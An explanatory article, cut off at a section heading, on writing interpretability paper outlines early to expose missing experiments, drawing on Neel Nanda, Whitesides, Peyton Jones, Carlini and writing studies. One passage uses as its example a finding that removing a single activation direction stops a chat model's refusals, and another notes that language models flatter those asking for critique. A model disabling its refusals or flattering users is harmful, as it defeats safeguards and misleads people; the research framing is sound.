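# Writing the Paper Outline Early to Find Missing Experiments in Interpretability Research

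## What Neel Nanda advises and when in a project it applies

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its behaviour, using its weights (the numbers set by training) and activations (the numbers it computes when processing a particular input). Neel Nanda, who leads research in this field at Google DeepMind, described it in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast as "using the internals of a model to understand it". The field's aims have changed recently. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the Google DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of models towards problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well. Lindsey (2026) describes a similar shift at the AI company Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

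Nanda has supervised more than 20 papers and mentors in MATS, a programme whose participants, many of them new to the field, write a paper over several months with weekly check-ins. He advises them to start writing well before the deadline. They should first list one to three claims in bullet points, with the evidence for each, then expand the list into an outline and the outline into prose. One of his reasons for starting early is that people often discover while writing that they haven't yet run an experiment the paper needs.

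Nanda's advice is spread over several posts from 2025. *How I Think About My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025), published on 26 April, sets out the stages of a project and where writing belongs among them. It is the first in a sequence of four posts. The last, *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, published on 12 May, covers claims, evidence and drafting in detail. *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, a longer guide for newcomers that he last updated in September 2025, repeats the main points and adds some exercises. He acknowledges that all of this advice rests on his own experience as a researcher and supervisor.

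### Claims, evidence and narrative

A claim is a specific statement that readers of the paper are meant to believe. Nanda's May post gives some templates: a method is the best one for a task by a stated metric, or a simple explanation accounts for a substantial part of a model's behaviour in some scenario. The wording of a claim sets its scope and level of confidence. An existence proof ("we found at least one example of this") needs only one trustworthy example, while a systematic claim ("this is common") needs results from a wide range of contexts. Authors can also hedge a claim or narrow it to particular situations. Nanda includes guarantees (statements that something is always true) only for completeness, since he has never seen a convincing one in deep learning.

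Evidence in machine learning usually comes from experiments. Nanda judges a result mainly by whether it should change a reader's beliefs about the claim, and much less by whether it looks like what a rigorous paper normally contains. If reading several examples from a dataset by hand is strong evidence, he tells authors to report that and explain why.

Nanda uses "narrative" to mean one to three claims, their evidence and the reason they matter, told as one connected account. He limits the number of claims because, in his experience, readers rarely take away more than a few sentences. If an author doesn't choose which details to drop, readers will still miss some, possibly the important ones. Nanda also warns that people with a good story are tempted to ignore results that contradict it.

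He takes apart one of his own papers to show how this works. It concerned grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, much later in training, suddenly starts to get unseen examples right. The paper made two claims:

- Nanda and his co-authors had fully reverse-engineered a tiny transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that had learned modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The evidence was an analysis of its weights and activations, together with causal interventions, meaning experiments that alter something inside the network to see what happens to the output.
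- The circuit that performs the addition forms gradually, well before the sudden improvement. The evidence was a set of progress measures, designed for the paper, that track the circuit during training and begin to shift well before the jump.

The claim about gradual formation shows how wording creates a need for experiments. Even a thorough understanding of the finished network could not have supported a claim about timing, so the team had to build a way to measure the circuit while it was still forming.

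### The four stages of a project

Nanda divides research into ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation. During ideation, the researcher chooses a problem or an area to focus on. This can take a long time, or almost none if a mentor supplies the problem. Nanda suggests that people without a mentor start by replicating and extending an existing paper.

Exploration has the looser aim of gaining information. A researcher may begin with a question as vague as what changes inside a language model when developers train it further to act as a chat assistant. At this point the right questions are still unclear, and Nanda recommends running many quick experiments, plotting the data in different ways and keeping a document of the most interesting results. In the September guide he says working out what is going on often takes more than half of a project. He thinks junior researchers get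 stuck here because they believe they should already have a hypothesis and a plan.

A researcher moves to the understanding stage when they have specific hypotheses, can write them down, and have some idea of what evidence would show them to be true or false. Nanda's example is the hypothesis that chat models store summarised information about the user's prompt at the special marker that ends a turn in the conversation. In the second post in the sequence, *My Research Process*, he cautions that a plausible hypothesis is not sufficient reason to move on, because it may fail to explain some anomalies, and further experiments may suggest rival hypotheses. He writes that researchers should normally assign most of their probability to "something I haven't thought of yet".

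During the understanding stage, researchers try to convince themselves that a hypothesis is true or false. This stage most resembles the popular picture of science, although they often have to return to exploration when a hypothesis is badly posed or a result looks strange.

Distillation begins when the researcher is fairly convinced of their findings. They then compress the findings into a few claims, strengthen the evidence until it would persuade a sceptic, and write the result up clearly. Nanda expects this stage to include a good deal of experimental work. By then the researcher knows which kinds of evidence are most promising, so he suggests running a more decisive version of an earlier experiment, or repeating it with more models and larger samples. Nanda adds that a slow but conclusive experiment can make sense during distillation, even though it is often a poor choice during exploration,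 when a quick and dirty one would teach more per hour.

### What "early" means

Early therefore means before the experiments are finished and well before the deadline. It does not mean before the research.

In his April post, Nanda says his rule for the people he supervises is to start distillation a month before the conference deadline. He repeats the rule in May, adding "if at all possible", and says the time is for repeated drafts, feedback and thinking about weaknesses. He does not explain why he chose a month, so it is best treated as a rule of thumb.

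Nanda says a researcher could start writing a paper once they have learned something insightful that could be made legible to someone else. To check this, he suggests they list what they have learned, go over the list carefully (ideally with another person), and ask how comfortable they would be defending the claim that there is meaningful, positive evidence for each item. He then suggests they consider why anyone else might care, looking in particular at whatever was hard to do. He concedes that this is difficult for beginners to judge and advises them to consult someone more experienced if they can.

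Nanda gives no explicit rule for a researcher who is a month from the deadline and not yet convinced of anything. He does say that the goal is to find the truth, not to produce an exciting paper, which seems to favour doing more research and submitting to a later conference.

Nanda doesn't want the paper to come first because, he argues, people who think about conference acceptance from the start tend to pick questions that look good and forms of evidence that reviewers like. His advice to newcomers is a partial exception. He recommends that they choose projects whose narrative will be fairly obvious, such as showing that a new method beats the best existing one in some domain on some metric. A researcher on such a project could write down the main claim on the first day, though it might turn out to be false.

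Nanda says researchers should verify their evidence before going into paper-writing mode, ideally by checking every experiment worth mentioning and at minimum 75% of them. For critical experiments, he recommends a second implementation using a different method where possible. The September guide adds that if a language model wrote most of the code for a key experiment, the researcher should rewrite it by hand. Outlining early is still useful because these checks only catch errors in existing results, and an outline helps identify results the paper still needs.

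Researchers can do a smaller version of the exercise earlier, while they are still testing a hypothesis. In the September guide, Nanda suggests setting a five-minute timer before a test and listing ways the hypothesis could be false, or writing the best possible case for it and seeing where the argument feels weak. The researcher then turns the weak points into experiments. Nanda also recommends keeping a running document of "things I believe to be true", with the hypotheses, experiments and results side by side. The document is structured much like an outline, but it is easy to change and doesn't commit the researcher to a paper.

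In the guide, Nanda advises beginners to spend a few weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, and he considers writing these up optional. Writing becomes a priority once they move on to sprints of one or two weeks and the longer projects that grow out of them.

### Why writing turns up missing experiments

In each of the three main posts, Nanda says that writing up research can help people understand it or see what is missing. In April he wrote that people often notice holes and missing experiments when they write things up, and that they commonly report not having really understood a project until they wrote about it. In May he wrote that he has often only properly understood an idea after writing it up himself. In September he included key limitations and forgotten experiments among the things people discover while writing.

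These reports come from one experienced supervisor. He does not say how many of the 20 or so papers gained an experiment this way, and he has no comparison group of projects that left the writing until the end. His advice is geared towards mechanistic interpretability papers, though he expects much of it to apply to the rest of machine learning and some of it to other fields. In a footnote, he says he does not claim to follow it all himself. There are still good reasons to expect early outlining to reveal missing experiments, and some of them are in the posts.

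Writing an outline exposes missing experiments mainly because distillation sets a higher bar than understanding. During understanding, the researcher has to convince only themselves, and they have seen all the evidence and probably like the hypothesis. A paper has to convince a more sceptical reader who has seen none of it, so, as Nanda points out, the author must make all the key evidence legible to an outsider. Suppose a researcher looks closely at a dozen prompts in one model and comes to believe that chat models store a summary of the prompt at the end-of-turn marker. That may be a reasonable way to form the belief, but the claim is about chat models in general, and the outline will show that the only evidence for it is twelve prompts in one model. The researcher must then either test more prompts and models or narrow the claim. The evidence was just as limited during understanding, but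 the researcher had no occasion to state the scope of the belief until they wrote the outline.

Tacit knowledge is another source of gaps. After months on a project, an author has absorbed a lot of context, such as how to get the method to work, which results to distrust, and a fuzzy sense of the overall picture. This context feels obvious, so the author overestimates what readers will understand, which Nanda calls the illusion of transparency. He discusses it mostly as a problem for readers, but it can also hide gaps in the evidence. An author who spells out each step for a stranger may find that one seemingly obvious step was an assumption nobody on the project had tested. That does not always call for a new experiment. Nanda likes to see intuitions that the author cannot fully defend in an appendix or an accompanying blog post, where the author can take more liberties and the main claims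 do not depend on those intuitions.

Sometimes the gap is large, and the researcher finds while trying to write that things are much messier than they thought. Nanda advises going back to understanding, or even to exploration, and says that this is normal and doesn't mean they did anything wrong. How practical this is depends on the time left before the deadline. With a month left, the researcher has a fair chance of running the missing test, particularly in mechanistic interpretability, where many experiments take minutes or hours. An author who finds the same gap two days before the deadline can weaken or remove the claim, but probably can't find out whether it was true. The same reasoning suggests that a month would be too short in a field where one experiment takes a season, and Nanda offers his account of the research process mainly for empirical sciences with short feedback loops.

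## How to write the outline and find the missing experiments

### From a list of results to an outline

The outline starts from the list of things learned that Nanda uses to judge whether a project is ready to write up. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, he suggests then explaining the work aloud to someone and asking them what was most interesting, or asking them to repeat it back. Planning a talk also works, as does giving the research notes to a language model and asking for the key points. After each attempt, the researcher considers what was missing, unnecessary or misleading, and tries again. If listeners repeat back a stronger claim than the researcher meant, readers will probably come away with it too. *Pre-Paper Talks*, a page on a University of Wisconsin computer science site, describes a similar exercise using bullet lists that colleagues can skim and sketches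 of the expected charts.

Next, the researcher reduces the project to one to three claims, adds a line on why each matters, and lists one to three key experiments under each. Other experiments can go in an appendix. The outline is short enough that a claim without convincing evidence is easy to spot. Nanda prefers one compelling experiment to several mediocre ones, but he also values different kinds of evidence. To check whether two experiments differ, he asks how well someone could predict the second result from the first. If the prediction would be easy, as with versions of the same measurement, the second experiment adds little evidence.

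Nanda then asks three questions about the compressed version. Take the earlier hypothesis that chat models store a summary of the user's prompt at the end-of-turn marker. Suppose a researcher has trained a probe (a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input) that can identify the prompt's topic from the activations at the marker.

- Do the experiments genuinely support the claim? The topic is only a small part of a summary. The researcher should also probe for other things, such as the user's tone or what they asked the model to do.
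- Could the evidence be flawed or misinterpreted? Chat formats differ between models, so the researcher may have taken activations from the wrong position. The prompts used for testing may also be too similar to those used to train the probe.
- Could the evidence be true and the claim false? The probe might work just as well at neighbouring positions, in which case there is nothing special about the marker. The model might also carry the information without using it. The researcher needs to probe the neighbouring positions, then alter the activations at the marker and see whether the reply changes.

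The last question is probably the most useful for finding missing experiments, because ruling out a rival explanation usually takes a new experiment, while checking for a bug often means repeating an old one. Nanda also asks authors to write down likely misconceptions, limitations and ways a reader might read too much into the work.

This is the time to get feedback, because Nanda finds it much faster and easier to comment on bullet points than on eight pages of dense prose. He recommends that people without a mentor swap drafts with someone else who is writing a paper. Once feedback turns up no serious problems, the author expands the bullet points into an outline of the introduction, then an outline of the whole paper, then draft figures, and finally prose. For each part of the full outline, Nanda asks what would go wrong if the author cut it. When the draft figures are ready, and before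 the author writes the prose, he asks again whether the results support the narrative and what is missing.

### How the wording of a claim sets the evidence it needs

One of Nanda's papers reported that a single direction in a chat model's activations controls whether the model refuses a request. Suppose a researcher has seen this in one model, on a few dozen prompts. The experiments still to run depend on how the researcher words the claim:

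- An existence proof: "In at least one chat model, removing one direction stops refusals." One model is enough, so the remaining work is to make sure the result is real. The researcher could write a second implementation and check that removing a random direction does not have the same effect.
- A systematic claim: "Refusal in chat models generally depends on one direction." This needs models of several families and sizes, and many kinds of harmful request.
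- A hedged claim: "There is tentative evidence that refusal depends on one direction." Fewer models will do, but the researcher still needs the random direction. If removing it works just as well, there is no evidence to be tentative about.
- A narrow claim: "In small models from this family, refusal depends on one direction." This needs thorough testing within the stated range and nothing outside it.
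- A comparative claim: "Removing the direction is a cheaper way to stop refusals than further training." This needs the competing method, run with equal care on the same models, and a measure of cost that covers both.

An author may have to compare their work with earlier work. Other researchers had already looked for a refusal direction, with less compelling results, so Nanda and his co-authors had to explain why their work was better. They pointed to much larger effects, more models and tests on downstream tasks.

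Ambitious wording also attracts more scrutiny. When Nanda reads a bold claim, he starts from a strong presumption that it is false and looks for holes. If he finds one the authors haven't checked, he generally moves on to another paper.

### Common gaps, and whether to run, narrow or cut

A researcher who finds a gap can run the missing experiment, narrow the claim to fit the existing evidence, or cut the claim. Nanda recommends each of these somewhere in his advice, though he doesn't set them out as a rule. The choice depends mainly on how important the claim is to the paper and how long the experiment would take. He thinks a fairly shallow case can be enough for a plausible but unimportant side claim.

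The most serious gap is usually the lack of a test that separates rival explanations. Nanda gives an example from his work on small networks that had learned a mathematical task. Before he and his co-authors had their key evidence, he worked out which algorithm he thought the network would follow, and he felt very confident. Follow-up work found that the network was doing something else, based on the same branch of mathematics. When such an explanation is the main claim, the researcher has to run an experiment for which the rivals predict different results. If that would take too long, they can narrow the claim to "these results are consistent with X" and name the rival. They should cut the explanation if a simpler one accounts for everything they observed.

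A paper that recommends a method needs a strong baseline, which is the simpler or standard method that the new one is compared against. Without that comparison, decent results show only that the method works. Nanda warns that researchers tend to put more effort into their new technique than into the baseline, which might do much better with proper tuning or a better prompt. For a technique that steers a model by altering its activations, he wants to see a comparison with simply changing the model's instructions. That comparison takes little effort, so there is little excuse for skipping it. An author who can't run a fair comparison should claim only that the method can do the task. If the baseline does better, the author should drop the claim that the new method is superior.

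Another common gap is the lack of an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a model or method to see what changes. If a new method makes three changes to standard practice and is tested only with all three together, nobody can tell which ones matter. Nanda cites RMU, a technique for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. The RMU paper said the technique relied on a meaningful direction in the activations, but later work found that a random direction did just as well if the added vector was large enough. Researchers should run an ablation for every part they credit. Without ablations, they can claim that the whole method works, but they can't say why. If removing a part makes no difference, they can drop it from the method.

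Sometimes the researcher has run the right experiment on too few models or samples. Nanda asks how consistent the results would be if the researcher ran similar experiments several times. He is also wary of the usual threshold of p < 0.05, which means that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong less than 5% of the time. He quotes a study of 103 attempts to replicate psychology findings, in which 74% of findings with p at or below 0.005 replicated, against 28% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. For exploratory work, he suggests scepticism about results with p of 0.001 or more. Adding prompts or training runs is often feasible, and is then the natural choice. If testing more models isn't feasible, the researcher can restrict the claim to those already tested. The paper should not claim an effect that the researcher can't distinguish from noise.

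Relying on hand-picked examples is the easiest gap to fix. The researcher can draw examples at random from data they already have and show them beside the hand-picked ones. If the random examples are much less convincing, they may have to narrow a general claim to an existence proof. If even the best example has an ordinary explanation, the researcher should drop the claim.

### A worked example: the grokking paper

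The grokking paper that Nanda breaks into claims and evidence, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), shows how these choices work in practice. In it, Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. After around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), accuracy on the test pairs suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

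The authors concluded that the network turns numbers into angles. For a frequency k, it represents a number *a* by the sine and cosine of *wa*, where *w* = 2πk/113. It then adds the angles for *a* and *b* using trigonometric identities, such as

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

Angles wrap around, just as the sums do. For each possible answer *c*, the network computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is correct. With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, for example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores widens the gap between it and the right answer. The main network in the paper used five of these "key frequencies".

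The table below is a reconstruction for teaching. It is not a record of how the authors worked.

| Claim | Evidence in hand | Sceptic's objection | Missing experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network adds numbers using a few key frequencies | The weights and activations have periodic patterns at these frequencies | The patterns may be there without the network using them | Remove the key frequencies from the output; separately, remove all the others |
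| It combines the angles using the identities | Removing the key frequencies ruins performance | A different algorithm could use the same frequencies | Replace the neurons' activations with the values that the proposed algorithm predicts |
| The circuit forms gradually, before the sudden improvement | Test loss (error on unseen pairs) stays high, then drops | Test loss measures only behaviour, so the circuit might have formed all at once | Track the network's use of the key frequencies throughout training |
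| Small transformers generally learn this algorithm for the task | A detailed analysis of one network | That network might be unusual | Repeat the analysis with other random seeds, network sizes, amounts of data and primes |
| Researchers can use such measures to forecast a sudden improvement | The measures change before test loss drops | The authors chose the frequencies by examining the finished network | Forecast the timing in a new training run before the improvement happens |

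The paper calls the periodic patterns "suggestive evidence" and then reports ablations. Removing any one key frequency from the output significantly increased the loss, while removing everything except the key frequencies reduced it by 70%. The second result rules out the possibility that removing just any part of the output increases the loss.

To test the algorithm itself, Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's middle layer closely matched a simple formula based on one key frequency. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. In a stricter test, they kept only the parts of the activations that correspond to the sine and cosine of *w*(*a* + *b*), and the loss fell by 77%. A different algorithm that used the same frequencies would be unlikely to still work after this change.

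Two measures based on the ablations test the claim about timing, and both can be calculated at any point in training. "Restricted loss" is the loss with only the key frequencies kept in the output. "Excluded loss" is the loss on the training pairs with the key frequencies removed. Removing them should barely raise the loss of a network that has memorised its training pairs, because memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, but should raise it a lot for a network that relies on the circuit. Excluded loss rose gradually between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test loss dropped suddenly only in the next phase, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay (a training rule that shrinks the weights) removed the memorised solution.

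The evidence supported a broad claim about the algorithm. Four more networks with different random seeds used the same method with different frequencies, and removing those frequencies made performance worse than chance. Every network trained with weight decay that learned to generalise used some version of the algorithm. The claim about grokking had to be narrower, because the networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a constraint that discourages memorising). They also generalised immediately when trained on 60% or more of the possible pairs, and no grokking was found with the prime 401.

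The claim about forecasting is one to cut, because Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they could not predict when the jump would come and left this to future work. They did avoid having to choose the frequencies in advance by calculating excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the maximum, but this still requires knowing that the network uses frequencies at all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, confirms that researchers still typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

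No row in the table calls for a baseline, because the authors weren't claiming that their method beat another one.

### Using a language model as the sceptic

A researcher can also ask a language model to raise the objections. Nanda warns that models are bad at giving critical feedback because they tend to flatter the person asking. He suggests wording the request so that criticism is the agreeable response, for example by telling the model that a friend wrote the outline and wants brutally honest comments, or that the researcher saw someone make the claim and doubts it. He also suggests giving one model's answer to another for criticism. The prompt could include two of the questions he recommends for red-teaming (looking for ways one's own work could be wrong): which alternative hypotheses could explain the observations, and which experiments could distinguish between them?

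In September 2025, Nanda wrote that red-teaming an argument this way probably wouldn't work but might be helpful. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a model told to be harsh may still invent faults, so the researcher should check each objection against the data before spending a week on a new experiment.

Other people have turned Nanda's advice into instruction files for AI assistants. skills.sh's *ai paper writing* comes directly from his article and includes modules on compressing the work to claims and red-teaming the evidence, with templates for an outline and an evidence audit. In Nous Research's *Research Paper Writing*, the assistant proposes a one-sentence contribution and asks the scientist whether the framing is right. Designing the core experiments comes later on its to-do list. An assistant following skills.cat's *ml paper writing* stops to ask for input if the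 results seem incomplete or inconsistent, which could reveal a missing experiment. But it chooses which results to show without waiting for approval, and only flags its choice. Researchers should check that choice because it can introduce cherry-picking.

There is some evidence that instruction files help models in general. In *LLM-generated skills work, if you generate them afterwards*, Goedecke discusses a paper in which the files helped, except when the models had written them. Goedecke blames this exception on the researchers asking for the files before the models had attempted the task.

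Condensed versions of the advice can also distort it. max-andr's *Comprehensive ML Paper Writing Guide* (2026) is a file for Claude that combines Nanda's advice with that of three other researchers. It covers the one to three claims, red-teaming and well-tuned baselines, but omits Nanda's three questions, his limit on experiments per claim and his advice on ablations, all of which help to find missing experiments. It also tells the writer to drop hedge words almost always, which could make a claim stronger than the evidence supports. One line reverses Nanda's advice. Nanda is more impressed when an experiment confirms a prediction made beforehand, whereas max-andr favours results obtained before the author formulated the claim. Anyone using the file should correct that line and add the three questions.

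## How early to start and what to write first

Nanda has researchers start writing the paper once they have findings, about a month before the deadline. Some experienced researchers in other fields start much earlier, and one recommends writing the paper before doing the research.

### Whitesides: the outline as a research plan

In October 1989 the Harvard chemist George Whitesides wrote a handout for his research group, which *Advanced Materials* published in 2004 as *Whitesides' Group*. He regards a paper as a way to plan research in progress as well as a record of finished work, and he calls a good outline "also a good plan for the research program". Students were to rewrite the outline throughout a project as it changed from mostly plan to mostly outline.

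The outline contains very little prose. It is an arrangement of data, with the objectives, hypotheses and conclusions that go with them. The student builds it in five steps:

1. Write down every important idea about the paper on a blank page, in any order. Useful questions include why you did the work, which hypotheses you meant to test and which you actually tested.
2. Sort the ideas into three heaps: introduction, results and discussion, and conclusions.
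3. Organise each section around figures, tables and equations. Whitesides may sketch a single figure five to ten times before he is happy with it.
4. Mark where missing data will go, how you expect them to look, and how you will interpret them if your hypothesis is correct.
5. Give the outline to your supervisor, who suggests changes and returns it. Agreement usually takes four or five rounds, often with additional experiments. Only then do you write the text.

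Whitesides wants students to write the first outline as soon as the basic structure of the project is visible. He tells them never to wait until data collection is "complete", because no project is ever complete. Even if the group decides to do a lot more work before organising a paper, he thinks the outline will have helped guide that work.

The fourth step is the most useful for finding missing experiments. One earlier hypothesis was that chat models summarise the prompt at the end-of-turn marker. Before testing other positions, the researcher could draw an empty graph of probe accuracy against position in the conversation. If the marker is special, accuracy should peak there. Drawing the axes makes it obvious that the researcher needs data from the neighbouring positions.

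Whitesides asks only what the data would mean if the hypothesis is correct. It seems worth also sketching what the data would look like if a rival explanation is correct, which in this example would be a flat line. If the two sketches look the same, the experiment can't separate the explanations, and the researcher learns this before running it.

He also prefers section headings that state a result, such as "The Rate of Self-Exchange Decreases with the Polarity of the Solvent", to vague ones like "Measurement of Rates". He recommends them to help the reader, but in an early outline a specific heading is also a claim that needs an experiment to support it.

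Whitesides expects the first plan to change. If the data test a different hypothesis better, he tells students to write down both and choose the best combination of hypotheses, objectives and data. Some researchers would object to forming a new hypothesis after seeing the results.

### Peyton Jones: write the paper, then do the research

Simon Peyton Jones, a computer scientist then at Microsoft Research, goes further in the slides for his talk *How to write a great research paper* (2015). He recommends writing the paper straight after having the idea, before doing the research. He argues that this is better because writing forces researchers to be clear and focused, makes clear what they don't understand, and lets other people check and criticise the idea.

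In *How to Write a Great Research Paper*, a summary of the talk, Konat adds that researchers who leave writing until the end may discover that weeks or months of programming were misdirected and that key points need more work.

Peyton Jones tells authors to write the list of contributions first and build the whole paper around it. Each contribution should be refutable, meaning that someone could show it to be false. "We study its properties" isn't refutable, but a claim to have proved that a programming language's type system is sound is, since a reader can look for a mistake in the proof. The author then identifies the evidence for each claim, which may be a theorem, a measurement, a comparison or a case study. If the author does this before the research, most of the evidence won't exist yet, so the author can use the list of contributions as a to-do list.

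He thinks a paper should have one clear idea, but the author may not know exactly what it is until they have written a good deal. He also thinks an idea that seems insignificant usually turns out to be more interesting once someone tries to write about it.

His advice probably works best when researchers can develop much of the idea by thinking. Several of his examples are about programming languages, where an author can work out a design on paper and see which theorems it needs. In interpretability, the main result is often a fact about a trained network that nobody could have worked out beforehand. Writing first can still show researchers what they need to measure, but any findings in the draft are guesses.

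### Carlini: a few sentences early, the paper late

In *How to win a best paper award*, Carlini (2026), a computer security and machine learning researcher, puts most of the writing after the experiments. He warns people not to go into research with the objective of writing a conference paper. They should aim to discover something "interesting, important, and new", and the paper will follow. He thinks someone who looks for the smallest contribution that still counts as a paper will produce mediocre papers. But when he has no hugely important idea, he considers it reasonable to write a good-enough paper anyway, because that work helps him find better ideas.

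The warning is about why someone does research, so it doesn't rule out an early outline. Well before starting on a paper, Carlini writes down its single idea in as few words as possible, and he expects every experiment to connect to it. He also frequently writes a best-case conclusion before doing any research, as if every experiment had turned out as he hoped. If all he can write is a restatement of the results, he drops the project. Writing this conclusion helps him judge whether the project would matter if it worked, but it gives no evidence that the idea is true.

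For that, he starts with the part of the problem that is most likely to fail and builds a quick prototype. He starts about five times as many papers as he finishes. If he wrote full drafts of them all in advance, he would throw most of them away, whereas a sentence and a conclusion take very little effort to write.

Carlini also looks for missing experiments, but he does it during the research. If a sceptical reader might ask a question about the set-up, he runs the experiment that answers it. He has spent several hours on work that only let him change "sometimes" to "usually". He wants no reader to finish the paper wishing for some obvious improvement. But he warns against running every related experiment, because that would take too long and obscure the main idea.

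He attributes his awards largely to luck, and all of this is one successful researcher's account of his own habits.

### Abstract, claims or data first

The four researchers also disagree about what to write first.

| Researcher | When to start | What to write first | When to write the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda | When there are findings to defend | A bullet list of claims and evidence | Before the outline, according to his summary |
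| Whitesides | When the project's basic structure is visible | Ideas, then figures and tables | When the paper is complete |
| Peyton Jones | As soon as there is an idea | A list of refutable contributions | Not specified |
| Carlini | After the experiments, except for a few sentences | The core idea and often a best-case conclusion | While writing up |

Nanda's advice is slightly inconsistent. The summary at the top of *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* gives the order as abstract, bullet-point outline, introduction and full draft. The detailed steps later in the post start with the bullet list, then move to an outline of the introduction, and don't include a separate step for the abstract.

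Drafting the abstract is a good way to test whether the claims fit together. Nanda's template has a sentence or two of context, then the main contribution, then roughly one sentence for each further claim or key piece of evidence. An author who can't fit the project into that form may have too many claims. Nanda also recommends including a concrete result. If the author has to leave a blank where the number should go, a measurement is missing.

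Starting with the abstract can be a problem because an abstract reads smoothly whether or not the evidence exists. Nanda accepts that its main sentence will lose some nuance, and Carlini tells authors to state the clean, true version of the result without hedging. This style is reasonable for a finished paper, but in an early draft it makes gaps harder to see than they are in a bullet list, and the author may get attached to a claim that is too strong.

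Starting from the data, as Whitesides does, suits a researcher who has plenty of results but doesn't yet know what they show together. Leaving the abstract until the end also makes it easier to change the conclusion. For most interpretability projects, a sensible order would be a bullet list of claims, then blank figures, then a trial abstract to check whether they form a coherent argument. The author can write the real abstract once the experiments are finished.

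### Which projects suit an early start

It makes sense to start very early when a project compares a new method with a baseline. The researcher can draw an empty main results table on the first day. It might have one row each for the new method, the baseline and every ablation, and a column for each model. Each empty cell is an experiment to run. The researcher can also see how much compute the experiments will need and drop some models if it is too much.

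In open-ended exploration, a full outline written in the first week would consist of guesses. Someone who wants to know what changes inside a language model during chat training, for example, has no claims to list yet. Nanda's running document of results and beliefs is more useful at that point. Whitesides's outline becomes practical when the researcher has a specific hypothesis, which is roughly when Nanda's understanding stage begins. They disagree less than their advice on when to start suggests, because Whitesides wants a plan to guide the remaining experiments, while Nanda's month is mostly for turning findings into a paper.

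Projects that extend an existing paper fall somewhere in between. The original paper supplies a list of claims and experiments, so the researcher can outline the replication immediately and leave the extension open.

If a project of any kind depends on one doubtful assumption, it makes sense to follow Carlini and test that first.

### What experiments on writing have found

Psychologists have tested whether outlining improves writing, and a few have asked whether it helps writers understand their subject. Their experiments used short texts, mostly by students, and none of those described here tracked a research project.

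Kellogg (1988), in *Attentional Overload And Writing Performance*, reported two experiments. In the first, judges gave higher ratings to documents whose writers had prepared a written outline. Writing a rough first draft instead of a polished one made no difference to quality. In the second, an outline made in the writer's head helped as much as a written one, so Kellogg concluded that the written outline was not working as a memory aid. Both kinds let writers spend more of their time turning ideas into sentences. A mental outline may not work as well as a written one on a project lasting months, because people forget things and a supervisor can't comment on an outline that isn't written down.

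In an earlier experiment in *Writing Performance* (Kellogg, 1987), outlining improved the letters that college students wrote but did not make the students more efficient overall. The paper also surveyed science and engineering faculty, and those who used written outlines more often tended to be more productive, though the survey can't show that outlines were the cause. *Writing Method And Productivity Of Science And Engineering Faculty* (Kellogg, 1986) also linked productivity to detailed outlines, but it found similar links for dictation machines and for vigorous exercise before or during writing.

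Better text doesn't necessarily mean better understanding. For *Discovery Through Writing*, Baaijen and Galbraith (2018) recruited 84 students at the University of Groningen and analysed results from 78. The students spent 10 minutes listing ideas about whether growing dependence on computers and the internet was a good thing. The researchers then randomly assigned them to spend five minutes either making a structured outline or summing up their opinion in one sentence. Everyone then had 30 minutes to write an article for the university newspaper. Immediately before and after writing, the students rated from 1 to 7 how much they felt they knew about the topic. Two judges rated the articles, and software recorded every keystroke.

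Students who outlined reported smaller gains in understanding. The gains were largest among students who made only the one-sentence plan and then wrote spontaneously, pausing briefly and revising sentences as they went. Students who reorganised their text more while writing also tended to report larger gains. Baaijen and Galbraith argue that people form some ideas while writing sentences, and that a detailed plan reduces this because the writer is mainly putting existing ideas into words.

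The effect varied between students. Baaijen, Galbraith and de Glopper (2014), in *Effects of writing beliefs and planning on writing performance*, had already analysed the same experiment using a questionnaire about the students' beliefs about writing. Outlining raised the quality of the article by an estimated 1.9 points on a 9-point scale among students who were less inclined to see writing as a personal process of developing ideas. About a third of the students saw writing as a way to develop ideas but also thought it should convey information from authoritative sources, and outlining significantly reduced their growth in understanding. That finding depends on a complicated interaction in a small sample, and Baaijen and colleagues call for a larger study.

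There are other reasons to be cautious about the results on understanding. The average rating rose by only 0.2 points. Students made the first rating just before writing, so it may already have included anything they learned while outlining. Self-rated knowledge is also an awkward measure here, because a researcher who discovers a missing experiment might reasonably feel they know less than before.

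Holdinga et al. (2021) also distinguished good writing from good thinking, and found that planning affected the quality of students' history texts but not the quality of their thinking. According to *Students' Disciplinary Writing Processes*, a thesis chapter that appears to cover the same study, the participants were 15 eleventh-grade students who thought aloud as they worked from sources.

None of these writers could run a new experiment, so the studies did not test the main benefit that Nanda and Whitesides expect from an outline. But they give some reason to doubt that an outline can replace writing in full sentences. Baaijen and Galbraith suggest settling on an overall goal, writing a spontaneous first draft, and then working out the structure. A researcher who can't get an outline to make sense could try this on a small scale by writing a rough page about what they think is happening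 in the model and then extracting the claims from it.

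## Objections to settling on a story early, and the replies

A researcher who outlines a paper early decides what to claim while some of the evidence is still missing. Warnings about this kind of commitment long predate neural network research, and some apply directly to Nanda's advice.

### Experiments that can only complete the story

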